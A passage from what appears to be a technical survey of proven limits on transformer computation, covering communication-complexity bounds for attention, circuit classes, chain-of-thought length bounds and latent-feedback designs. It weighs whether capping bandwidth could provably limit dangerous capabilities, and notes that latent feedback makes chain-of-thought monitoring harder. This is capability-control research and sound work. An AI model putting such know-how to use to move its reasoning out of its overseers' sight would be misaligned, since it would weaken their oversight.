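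Some tasks become easy with unlimited precision. Recognising palindromes takes many bits because it requires comparing the two halves of a string. But Kozachinskiy shows that one head with unlimited precision can do it by adding up the differences between mirrored positions, each divided by a higher power of ten than the last. The total is zero only for a palindrome.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to triple matching and to tasks such as checking whether two researchers share a co-author. They proved that the number of heads, their width or the size of the network must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length. The theorem does not specify that power, so it gives no threshold for a real layer. They also designed Strassen attention, which scores triples of tokens instead of pairs, and showed that a single small Strassen layer can do all these tasks. A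 limit proved for standard attention may therefore not hold if a developer changes the attention formula.

### The number of heads

Some one-layer limits have little to do with bandwidth. Alice and Bob need to communicate only one bit to compute the parity of a list split between them, meaning whether it has an odd number of ones. Yet *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with unlimited width and precision.

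The arithmetic of attention prevents the layer from computing the parity of k + 1 bits. The layer's decision depends on the sign of a sum of k fractions. Putting the fractions over a common denominator gives a sum of products with k factors each, and each factor depends on at most one input bit. Each product therefore depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits, but flipping any single bit changes the parity.

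Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions, and a layer with k heads can compute only a tiny fraction of them unless k is very large. For 40 bits, 2ⁿ/n² is about 690 million, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. This counting argument doesn't identify a specific hard function, so a developer could not use it to show that a given dangerous task is impossible.

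These results also leave out the feed-forward network that follows attention in a real layer. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) notes that one head can compute parity if the network after it can grow with the input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer of fixed size fails on long enough lists and that parity requires a minimum of two layers.

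### Why the argument stops at one layer

The third premise requires a theorem about the architecture at its real size, and Peng and colleagues provide one for a single layer. Their inequality has no unspecified constants, and its threshold for a Gemma layer corresponds to about 3,100 facts, which would fit into Gemma's maximum input at ten tokens each. They think a real layer may fail on much smaller lists, because the proof lets the players encode their lists however they like, while a head can send only weighted sums. Turning this observation into a stronger theorem is an open problem.

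But Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In the second layer, each token's key and value depend on that token's output from the first, so Alice and Bob must finish the first layer for all their tokens before starting the second. If each has half of a 32,768-token text, Alice has to send a 16,448-bit message for each of Bob's 16,384 tokens, or about 269 million bits in total. Sending Bob her half of the text would take only 294,912 bits.

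A better protocol of the same kind would not solve the problem. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that small two-layer transformers can compare two strings however their bits are divided between Alice and Bob. To make this comparison themselves, Alice and Bob must exchange as many bits as one of the strings contains. Any protocol that can reproduce every two-layer transformer therefore needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the input, even if the layers are small. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the only unconditional lower bound for several layers as of February 2026 was in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), which covers only models whose tokens cannot receive information from later text.

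## What is proved for models with many layers

With several layers, counting the bits that pass between two halves of a text proves nothing, because Alice has to send a separate message to each of Bob's thousands of tokens. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu avoid this problem by dividing the text very unevenly. If Bob has only the last ten tokens of a 32,768-token text, one layer of Gemma 3 1B can bring him 10 × 16,448 = 164,480 bits. Alice's part of the text holds 32,758 × 18 = 589,644 bits, so she can no longer send him all of it in one layer.

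Their proof also depends on which direction information moves. Gemma and nearly all other chat models are decoders, in which a token can use only the text before it. In an encoder, a token can also use the text after it.

### A task for three layers but not two

Chen, Peng and Wu study a longer form of function composition, in which each later step also needs a detail that appears only at the end of the prompt. For example, a prompt might begin with company records giving the city where each manager worked each year, followed by a shorter list naming the manager of each department. The prompt ends with a department and a year, and the model has to name the city where that department's manager worked that year.

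Three layers are enough. In the first layer, the department's token looks up the manager. In the second, the year's token copies the manager's name from the department's token, and in the third, the year's token looks up the city. With only two layers, the year's token receives the manager's name in the last layer, so there is no layer left in which to look up the city.

If the records cover only a few years, the model can take a shortcut. In the first layer, each entry in the list of managers collects that manager's cities for every year, while the year's token copies the department. In the second layer, the year's token finds the department's entry and picks out the right city. This works only if the cities for all the years fit into one attention message, so a wide channel can replace a layer. The theorem rules out the shortcut by using so many years that the cities don't fit.

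The general task has L tables and takes L steps. According to the theorem, an L-layer decoder cannot do the task correctly on every input if Hdp is at most n to the power 1/16ᴸ, where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do it with a fixed number of heads and with width and precision that grow only as a power of log n.

### The proof

Chen, Peng and Wu's autoregressive communication model represents the decoder as a conversation between L + 2 players. Each table has its own player, another player has the starting value (the department), and the last has the details for the later steps (the year). The players follow the order of the text, and each attention layer is one round. In a round, each player shows all its information to the players before it, and each of those players sends back a reply. Only the replies are limited, to 2Hdp bits for each token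 the receiver holds, which is enough for the sums that the attention heads need.

Since showing doesn't count toward the communication limit, two players would find any task easy. The later one would show the question, and the earlier one would send back the answer. With more players, the later ones don't know the right question at first. For example, the player with the year cannot ask about the manager until someone has worked out who the manager is.

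Players must also forget what later players showed them as soon as they reply. This matches a decoder, where an earlier token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens. If the player with the city records could remember the first round, they would know the department, its manager and the year, and could send the answer in the second round.

The proof finds a large set of inputs that the later players cannot tell apart, which Chen, Peng and Wu call an indistinguishable decomposition. In the two-layer example, it starts with all possible lists of managers and all possible city records. There are at most 2ᵇ different replies of b bits, so at least a fraction 1/2ᵇ of the tables produce the most common reply. By fixing common replies, the proof finds a large group of manager lists that, after the first round, look the same to the players with the department and the year.

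So in the second round, those two players show the player with the city records the same thing, whichever list from the group is in use. The proof has to fix only one reply to each of the two players, rather than a different one for each list, so a very large number of possible city records still fit all the replies.

The player with the year receives the same replies for all these records and so gives the same answer for all of them. But there are so many records that two must disagree about some manager and year the question could be about, and the answer is wrong for one of the two. This last step repeats the argument about the eight doors. For deeper models, the proof adds one table and one round at a time, and each time the tables have to be far larger than before.

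*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) also uses this communication model to bound the width that decoders need for another task, an iterated version of the index problem.

### The theorem at real sizes

The 32-head layer from the one-layer examples has Hdp = 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536, or 2¹⁶. For one such layer, the theorem applies only if the sixteenth root of n is at least 2¹⁶, so the input must have at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with 78 digits. For two layers it must have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with 1,234 digits. Each further layer raises the required length to the sixteenth power. Gemma 3 1B has a smaller Hdp of 16,384 but 26 layers, so the required length is a number with about 8.5 × 10³¹ digits. (The formula is a simplified one. The exact task sizes in the proof come to about 2²⁶⁸ tokens for one layer and 2²²⁴⁰ for two, which makes no practical difference.)

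A developer could instead start from a realistic input length and calculate how tight the cap on Hdp would have to be. For a million tokens and one layer, Hdp could be at most 1,000,000 to the power 1/16, or about 2.4 bits, which allows one head that passes on a single two-bit number. For two layers, the limit is 1.06 bits.

Much of this weakness comes from the method of proof. With one layer, the task is to look up a single entry in a list, such as Einstein's birthplace. The one-layer theorem of Peng and colleagues already applies to the 32-head layer once the list has 5,335 entries. A better proof might lower the thresholds for several layers too, but even if the exponent were 1/L instead of 1/16ᴸ, the bound for a 26-layer model with Gemma's Hdp would apply only at 2³⁶⁴ tokens or more.

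The theorem also gives no error rate, so a decoder below the bound might fail on only one input. No theorem of this kind currently applies to ordinary transformers with more than one layer at the size of a real model, so the third premise fails for them.

### State-space models

Limits are easier to prove for state-space models, because each layer carries information along the text only in a running state of fixed size. Zubić and colleagues consider prompts of 1 + (L + 3)N tokens, which give a starting value and then L + 3 lookup tables with N entries each. They prove that an L-layer model can compose all the tables only if d²p is at least on the order of N/L³, where d is how many numbers one layer's state holds.

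The d² comes from the way a block of text changes the state. For a given input to the layer, each token multiplies the state and adds something to it. Suppose the state is a single number, h. If one token doubles it and adds 1, and the next triples it and adds 4, the result is 3(2h + 1) + 4 = 6h + 7. The numbers 6 and 7 describe the combined effect of both tokens, and two numbers are enough for a block of any length. For a state of d numbers, the description has d² numbers for the multiplication and d for the addition.

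In the proof, each table has a player, and all players send their messages at the same time. No player knows what state will arrive from the earlier text, so each has to describe what their block would do to any state. If d is 1,024 and each number has 16 bits, this description has about 16.8 million bits, although the state itself has only 16,384.

Alice then plays all the odd-numbered tables and Bob all the even-numbered ones. They exchange L + 1 messages, each containing at most L + 3 descriptions. The pointer-chasing bound of Mao and colleagues requires a total on the order of N/(L + 3) bits, so each description must have on the order of N/((L + 1)(L + 3)²) bits, or roughly N/L³. This threshold falls only as the cube of the number of layers because every later token uses the same description, whereas in attention each later token receives its own message.

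Both examples here assume that the bound's unspecified constant is 1. For a 48-layer model with d = 1,024 and p = 16, the bound starts to apply when N, the number of entries in each table, is about 1,024² × 16 × 48³, or 1.9 trillion. With 51 tables, the prompt would have about 95 trillion tokens. At ordinary lengths, the bound restricts only small, shallow models. If a four-layer model reads a million tokens, each of its seven tables has about 143,000 entries, and d²p must be at least about 2,200 bits. With p = 16, a state of 12 numbers meets that requirement.

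Unlike the theorem for decoders, this bound allows an error rate of up to one third. By Yao's argument, there is a distribution of inputs on which every model below the bound is wrong at least a third of the time. The bound also holds if the model writes out reasoning after it has read the whole prompt. But with four more layers, the task becomes possible. Zubić and colleagues construct a model with L + 4 layers that composes the L + 3 tables exactly, using a single number in each state and a precision on the order of log N bits.

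A simpler limit does apply to state-space models at ordinary lengths. Everything the 48-layer model retains from a text must fit in its 48 states, which hold 48 × 1,024 × 16 = 786,432 bits in total. If the text is a list of random 18-bit tokens followed by a question about one entry, the argument about the eight doors proves that the model fails on some list of 43,691 tokens. This limit concerns recall, and it does not apply if the question comes before the list.

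### Hybrid and sparse attention

Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps running totals of fixed size instead of going back over all the earlier tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof of Chen, Peng and Wu to these hybrids. It shows that L − 1 layers of ordinary attention, each followed by 2 to the power 3L² layers of linear attention, cannot perform L-step composition if Hdp is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ⁻².

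For two-step composition, that means one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear ones. A model with three ordinary layers can do the same task with a small width, so even thousands of linear layers do not make up for the missing ordinary ones. But the thresholds are even further beyond practical input lengths than before. With Hdp = 65,536, the two-step result needs an input of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ tokens.

The required width falls more slowly as the number of steps grows if information moves strictly one way. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) draws on an older theorem by Viola and Wigderson that q + 1 players sending one-way messages need on the order of n^(1/q) bits to compose q functions. If each function is a table with a million entries and the constants are 1, that is about 1,000 bits for two functions and 100 for three.

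Ye and colleagues also study a single layer of sparse attention, which saves computation by compressing blocks of B tokens and reading only the most relevant blocks in full. One small head of ordinary attention can find pairs that add up to a multiple of M, but a sparse layer needs an Hdp on the order of B log n to do the same. For a million tokens and a constant of 1, a layer with Hdp = 65,536 would fall below this bound once blocks exceeded about 3,300 tokens. A change meant to save computing time can therefore also create a provable limit, though this result covers only one layer.

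### Long chains of lookups in few layers

A transformer does not always need a separate layer for each step of a chain. In the k-hop version of the induction heads task, the model must repeat the lookup k times, each time starting from the token it found last. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, show that a transformer can solve this task with a number of layers proportional to log k.

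The construction doubles the length of the jump at each stage. The model first computes where one hop leads from each token. It then looks up the result stored at that destination to find where two hops lead. The next stage gives four hops, and the one after that eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 hops, and 20 cover more than a million. Every stage runs on all the tokens in parallel, including those that turn out not to be on the chain. Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on the task and found that the depth needed followed the same pattern and that the trained models worked similarly to the construction.

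Doubling fails on the task of Chen, Peng and Wu because the details for the later steps come last, where a decoder's earlier tokens cannot attend to them. An encoder's tokens can attend to later ones, so an encoder needs only on the order of log L layers for the same L steps. The number of layers a dangerous task takes therefore depends less on its number of steps than on whether the model can prepare the later steps before it finishes the earlier ones.

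Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that a transformer needs at least roughly log k layers. They compare transformers to a network of computers, each of which can hold only a small part of the input in memory. In each round, a computer can do any calculation on what it holds, but it can send and receive only as much as fits in its memory. Such a network can simulate any transformer whose total width grows more slowly than the input, in a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers.

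The lower bound relies on a well-known but unproved conjecture about these networks. Suppose N points form either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and each computer has only a few of the links. The conjecture is that telling the two cases apart takes on the order of log N rounds. The bound is also asymptotic, so it offers no guarantee for a model of a given size.

### Circuits with a fixed depth

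Circuit complexity gives a different kind of limit, which depends on depth and very little on width. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits it receives. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

Theorists classify problems by how the circuits that solve them grow with the input. AC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size in the input length, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. NC1 allows the depth to grow as the logarithm of the input length, but each gate can take at most two inputs. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that AC0 is strictly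 smaller than TC0 and that every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

Transformers with a fixed number of layers stay within TC0 because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add a long list of numbers, multiply, divide and approximate exponentials. An attention layer needs little else, so each layer adds only a constant amount of depth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal, who assume that the number of bits used for each number grows as the logarithm of the input length.

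If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate nested logical formulas of every length in one forward pass, because that problem is as hard as any in NC1. With or without a bandwidth cap, this limit would apply even to very wide models, because a polynomial-size circuit can simulate a transformer of any polynomial width.

### Why encoders are harder to bound

Chen, Peng and Wu could prove their theorem without settling any open question about circuits because each position in a decoder can use only itself and earlier positions. They show that a similar theorem for encoders would imply new lower bounds for circuits of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove such bounds.

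The best known lower bounds for these circuits are very weak. Some problems provably need at least n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires at depth d, where c is a constant greater than 1. If c were 2, the bound at depth ten would be only about n^1.001 wires. A circuit that reproduces a single attention layer already has at least on the order of n² wires, because attention compares every pair of tokens, so these bounds cannot rule out an encoder.

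Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, prove a similar barrier for simple feed-forward networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 if it is not. The barrier arises because these networks can copy a threshold circuit gate by gate with twice the depth. Let z be a gate's weighted sum minus its threshold, and suppose z is a whole number. The gate should output 1 if z is 0 or more, and 0 otherwise. To copy it, one unit receives z + 1, another receives z, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. If z is 2, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If z is −1, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Any proof that small networks of this kind cannot solve a yes-or-no problem must therefore also prove that small threshold circuits cannot.

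Krishnan and Mossel also discuss Razborov and Rudich's natural proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs rely on a property that is easy to check and that most functions have, but no function in the circuit class has. For TC0, such a property would distinguish random functions from certain pseudorandom ones that TC0 circuits can compute. Cryptographers assume that no efficient test can do this, so a lower-bound proof for TC0 probably has to avoid relying on such a property.

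### Circuit depth as communication

Karchmer and Wigderson showed in 1990 that circuit depth can be expressed as a communication problem. For any yes-or-no function, Alice receives an input for which the answer is no, Bob receives one for which it is yes, and they must find a position where their inputs differ.

Suppose the question is whether a string has an odd number of ones. Alice has 0110, which has an even number, and Bob has 0100, which has an odd number. They first compare the parity of their first halves. Both halves are 01, which is odd, so their strings must differ in the second half. They then compare the third bit, where Alice has 1 and Bob has 0, so they have found a position where their strings differ. For n bits, this takes about log₂ n comparisons, each requiring two bits of communication.

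The players can use a circuit for the function to decide what to say, provided the circuit applies NOT only to its inputs. The final gate outputs 1 on Bob's input and 0 on Alice's. If it is an OR gate, at least one of the wires into it is 1 for Bob, and Bob names such a wire. The same wire is 0 for Alice, because an OR gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0. If the final gate is an AND gate, Alice names a wire that is 0 for her, and it must be 1 for Bob. They follow the named wire back to the next gate and repeat this until they reach an input bit, which must differ between them.

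The conversion also works in the other direction. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) states that a circuit of depth d whose gates take at most 2ᵐ inputs exists if and only if the players can win in d rounds with at most m bits per round. With two-input gates, the depth equals the number of bits. A problem is therefore outside NC1 exactly when its game needs more than any fixed multiple of log n bits.

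In the game, both players have a complete input, and their messages do not correspond to data that crosses a cut in the machine. So a developer could not enforce the result by capping a channel's bandwidth.

Korten's paper uses the game to prove that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute parity without majority gates. Theorists have known this since the 1980s, but earlier direct communication proofs covered only depths three and four. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the initial proof for all depths on its own. The proof shows that the players cannot win the parity game in d rounds if the input has n bits, where n is at least 64 to the power 3ᵈ, and each message has at most n^(1/3ᵈ) bits.

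For two rounds, the proof applies only to inputs of at least 2⁵⁴ bits, and at that length it rules out messages of up to 64 bits. As in the theorem about decoders, each extra round makes the bound much weaker. Korten then raised the exponent from 1/3ᵈ to 1/(2d − 2) and, with further help from the model, to 1/(d − 1), which is essentially the best possible. For ten rounds, these better arguments raise the exponent from 1/59,049 to 1/9.

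The result does not limit transformers, which can compute parity. Korten hopes the method will eventually help prove that some efficiently solvable problem is outside NC1, but has no clear idea yet whether it will.

### Are TC0 and NC1 different?

AI systems proved several major lower bounds in November 2026, mostly for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, rather than for Boolean circuits. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that arithmetic circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is no such proof for Boolean circuits.

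The matrix paper has one consequence for Boolean circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) derives from it that these circuits need slightly more than a linear number of gates to check a list for repeated entries. TC0 allows any polynomial number of gates, so this bound is far too small to separate TC0 from NC1.

Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers OpenAI's releases up to October 7, lists no separation among its theory results, and the November results do not provide one. The question still appears to be open in early December 2026, though perhaps not for long. Computational Complexity reports that most people expect a Boolean version of the matrix bound to take a long time, but its reply, "Just wait 35 days," suggests that one could come much sooner.

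A separation would prove that every transformer of fixed depth fails on some problem in NC1 once the inputs are long enough, but it would not by itself show how long they must be. A model with 26 layers and a maximum input of 32,768 tokens might still solve the problem on every input up to that length.

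## The channel between one token and the next

Most of the limits above apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning runs one pass for every token, and each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. The written token is a narrow channel that ordinary language models already have. In Gemma 3 1B, a token carries 18 bits, compared with 18,432 for a hidden state.

The width of this channel matters because the cache passes results only to higher layers. If layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers computes an intermediate result at one token, at most six more layers can build on it at later tokens. A chain of unwritten steps can therefore pass through at most 26 layers, however long the text is. Wang and colleagues call unwritten results "depth-frozen". To work on a result with all 26 layers again, the model has to write it down. If the result doesn't fit into one token, the model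 must spread it over several or compute it again.

Ordinary transformers have this restriction because it makes training fast. During training the whole text is known in advance, and no layer needs a higher layer's output from an earlier token, so a computer can process all tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. But a model generating text must produce tokens one by one anyway, and Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction then brings no benefit.

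### What written steps make possible

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the paper's construction, each written token is the output of one gate. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, a NOT gate that reverses the first input, and an AND gate that combines the result with the second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model first writes 1 for the NOT gate. In the next pass, attention fetches the second input and the token just written, the feed-forward network applies AND to them, and the model writes 1 again. The model stores its list of gates in the position encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's position in the text.

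When a model writes a result as a token, that result is fed back into the first layer, so a circuit of depth 1,000 needs no more layers than one of depth two. Each token in the construction carries only one bit, so even a cap of one bit per token would not stop a model from computing a large circuit if it could write enough tokens. The channel doesn't have to carry all the information the model uses, because attention can read the input and all earlier tokens at every step.

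The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, with a different set for each input length, but it doesn't show that training would find them. But Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing, while models that wrote out the intermediate results learned the task.

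Very short chains add little computational power. If a model writes 20 one-bit tokens, there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible chains. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written next. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a model stays within AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision, if its chain grows only logarithmically with input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, finds that chains that grow in proportion to the input add more power on sequential problems.

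He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study what happens when someone replaces a model's finished chain with filler or a copy of the question. Producing the filler and then the answer takes only a fixed number of passes, so the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best constant-depth circuit for the task. They call this limit the task's ceiling. One task is to combine a long series of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. They put its ceiling at one in 60, the same as guessing. For models whose precision grows with the input, this can be true only if TC0 and NC1 differ, because NC1 circuits can solve the task.

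He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, using series of 8 to 128 rearrangements. The models were always right with their chains but did no better than chance without them. When the researchers erased the chains of existing open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The ceiling for these problems is unknown, so the results show that these models depend on their chains, but not that every model would. The theorems also apply to chains that people can't read.

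### How many tokens a task takes

If a model can write an unlimited number of tokens, limiting how much information each token carries rules out very few computations. Lower bounds on the length of the chain of thought show which further computations a limit on the number of tokens would rule out.

*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives the exact minimum number of steps a simplified transformer needs to compute a function. The transformer has one layer with one head, which attends only to the token with the highest score (hard attention). The minimum equals the function's rank, which can be described using a guessing game. A player works out the function's value for a hidden input by asking questions such as "is the first entry 4?", and only yes answers are counted. The rank is the number of yes answers that the best strategy needs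 on the hardest input. One step of hard attention can replace a series of questions that ends in a yes, because the head ranks all combinations of position and content by score and returns the first one that occurs in the input.

Iterated composition is pointer chasing in a single list of n numbers. Barceló and colleagues prove that t lookups take exactly t steps if n is greater than 2t, and that adding heads doesn't reduce that number once the list is long enough. Their model returns a whole vector at each step, and the bound holds for vectors of any width and precision. So for this task and this kind of model, widening the channel from a token to a hidden state would not reduce the number of steps.

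Real attention averages over many tokens, which makes bounds harder to prove. Barceló and colleagues cite a result by Peng and colleagues that a single ordinary attention layer needs a number of steps proportional to t = √(n/(Hdp)). For the 32-head layer from the earlier examples and a list of about a million entries, t is four. Models with more layers may also do several lookups per token.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows any fixed number of layers. It proves that parity, multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph all need chains of thought that grow at least linearly with input length. For parity, the proof fixes some input bits so that they draw every head's attention, which leaves each hidden state dependent on only a few of the remaining bits. If the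 chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer. But parity depends on every bit, so the answer must be wrong for some setting of the bits still free.

This bound does not apply to real transformers, because ordinary attention can compute parity without a chain. But models have trouble learning to do this. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded only if the chain included at least about every third intermediate result.

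*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that is closer to a system with a bandwidth cap. The model splits the text at an arbitrary point. Computation on the later part receives only a summary of a few bits from the earlier part, plus a few individual tokens that it can select. Being able to select tokens makes some tasks much easier than they are for Alice and Bob. For example, comparing two long strings takes only a fixed amount of bandwidth, because attention can search for a position where the strings differ and fetch that one token.

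Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, if the bandwidth per step is fixed, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for three other tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding a triple that includes the last number and adds up to a multiple of M, and deciding whether a path connects two points. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but look the same to the model at every step, so it writes the same chain for both. Pointer chasing needs a chain whose length is proportional to the number of lookups, however large the table is. When the researchers gave the first three tasks to GPT-5.2, the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input, and a small token budget made the answers much worse.

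These bounds don't specify the constants that a developer would need to set a budget. Under the same model of bandwidth, any problem that a computer can solve can also be split into steps that each need only a fixed bandwidth. A per-token cap therefore limits how much a model can work out without writing, but it limits what the model can do in total only if the designer also limits how much it writes.

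### Reasoning in hidden states

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposes *Coconut*, a design that widens the channel. The model can switch to a mode in which it writes nothing and instead feeds the last layer's hidden state straight back to the first layer as the next input. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, to do this by starting with written solutions and replacing the written steps with hidden states in stages, beginning with the first step.

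ProsQA is a set of puzzles that require finding a path of up to six steps through a web of related concepts. The model solved more of them than a version that wrote out its reasoning, which often took a wrong path early and then invented links. But training was slow, because each hidden state depends on the one before and the model has to compute them in order.

A hidden state can keep several possible paths open at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works for deciding which points a path can reach in a graph. The hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each point reached so far, and each step adds all the points one link further on. Starting from A, if A links to B and C, and these link to D and E, the state contains A, B and C after one step and all five points after two. A two-layer transformer can solve the task in as many steps as there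 are links between the two points farthest apart. The best method known for written tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n points, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many.

The construction gives each point its own direction in the hidden state, so the state must have at least as many numbers as there are points. A single written token can't hold an arbitrary set of these points. A graph with 100 points has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so specifying one takes 100 bits, or at least six 18-bit tokens.

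*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison to circuits in general. Written reasoning can compute a circuit one gate at a time, while reasoning in hidden states can compute a whole level at once if the model is wide enough. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions arranged in ten levels, so it would need about 1,023 written steps or ten hidden ones. If the number of steps can grow only as a fixed power of log n, Xu and Sato prove that hidden-state reasoning solves strictly more problems, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. With polynomially many steps, both can compute any circuit of polynomial size, so the wider channel saves steps but doesn't let the model solve any more yes-or-no problems.

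One advantage of written reasoning over hidden-state reasoning is that the model picks each token partly at random, so it can run algorithms that depend on random choices, such as sampling to estimate how many solutions a problem has. Hidden-state reasoning is deterministic between outputs. Xu and Sato prove that, if another standard conjecture holds, it can't match written reasoning on some of these estimates.

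The experiments used a model that reruns its layers on the whole text. It reached 99.4% accuracy on arithmetic expressions when it ran its layers four times, while a model with 64 written steps reached 82.5%. Each run takes more computation than writing a token, so the first model used fewer steps but not necessarily less computation.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut replaces written tokens with hidden states. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and sends the hidden state back with it. The first layer's next input is

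u = (Wᴴh) ⊙ σ(Wᴳe)

Here h is the last layer's hidden state from the previous step, and e is the list of numbers the model looks up for the token it has just written. Wᴴ and Wᴳ are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If the hidden state contributes 2 at some position in the list and the token contributes 0.25, the first layer receives 0.5 there. The numbers therefore come from the hidden state, and the token scales them. The two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

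Wang and colleagues' models have 24 layers, a hidden state of 1,536 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. The capacity of the return path increases from about 17 bits, enough to identify one token, to 24,576 bits, the size of the hidden state at 16 bits per number.

Training is harder because each token's input now depends on the previous token's last-layer state, so the model can no longer process all the tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with several passes over the same text. The first is an ordinary pass. The second combines each token with the previous token's last-layer state from the first pass, and a third does the same with the states from the second. Each pass still processes all the tokens in parallel.

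Extra passes take more compute, so the researchers used ordinary training for the first 75% of the run. In one model with a billion parameters, they used two passes for the rest of the run, and the feedback became unstable when it ran for more steps than in training. When they used three passes for 3% of the training, the feedback remained stable even after 1,000 passes.

The largest models trained on 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, one of them scored 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 46.4% on HumanEval, a programming test. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% and 44.9% with the same number of tokens, and 70.1% and 50.0% with a trillion. Wang and colleagues compare the overall gain to that from about 1.5 times as many training tokens, but it comes partly from more computation. With its extra passes, the first model took as much computation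 to train as an ordinary transformer would on 600 billion tokens.

Latent feedback also shortened the written reasoning in some settings, most clearly before instruction training and when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary written solutions teaches the model to write everything out again. They acknowledge that latent feedback makes it harder to monitor a model through its chain of thought, because more computation happens between written steps.

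One of their tests suggests that the models made little use of long unwritten chains. The researchers used three parallel passes to reconstruct the model's cache from four written solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens each. The reconstructed cache had an error of about 1.2%, and with it the model predicted the same next token 99.88% of the time. In three passes, information can return from the last layer to the first only twice, so longer chains of feedback can have had almost no effect on these predictions. But a proof about all possible weights can't rely on this result, because other weights might use much longer chains.

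### Later latent-feedback results

Two later papers tested whether the gains persist against stronger baselines. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, November 2026) compared latent feedback with ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computation to make extra passes over their training data. The models had 60 to 778 million parameters.

Whether latent feedback reduced computation depended on how much training data was available. With a computing budget of two ordinary passes over the data and only 12.5 unique training tokens per parameter, it needed 8% more computation than an ordinary transformer to reach the same prediction accuracy. With 100 tokens per parameter it needed 15% to 18% less, and with 400 it needed 44% to 48% less. Huang and colleagues report that the median model with one to ten billion parameters now trains on 1,040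 tokens per parameter, well within the range where latent feedback helps.

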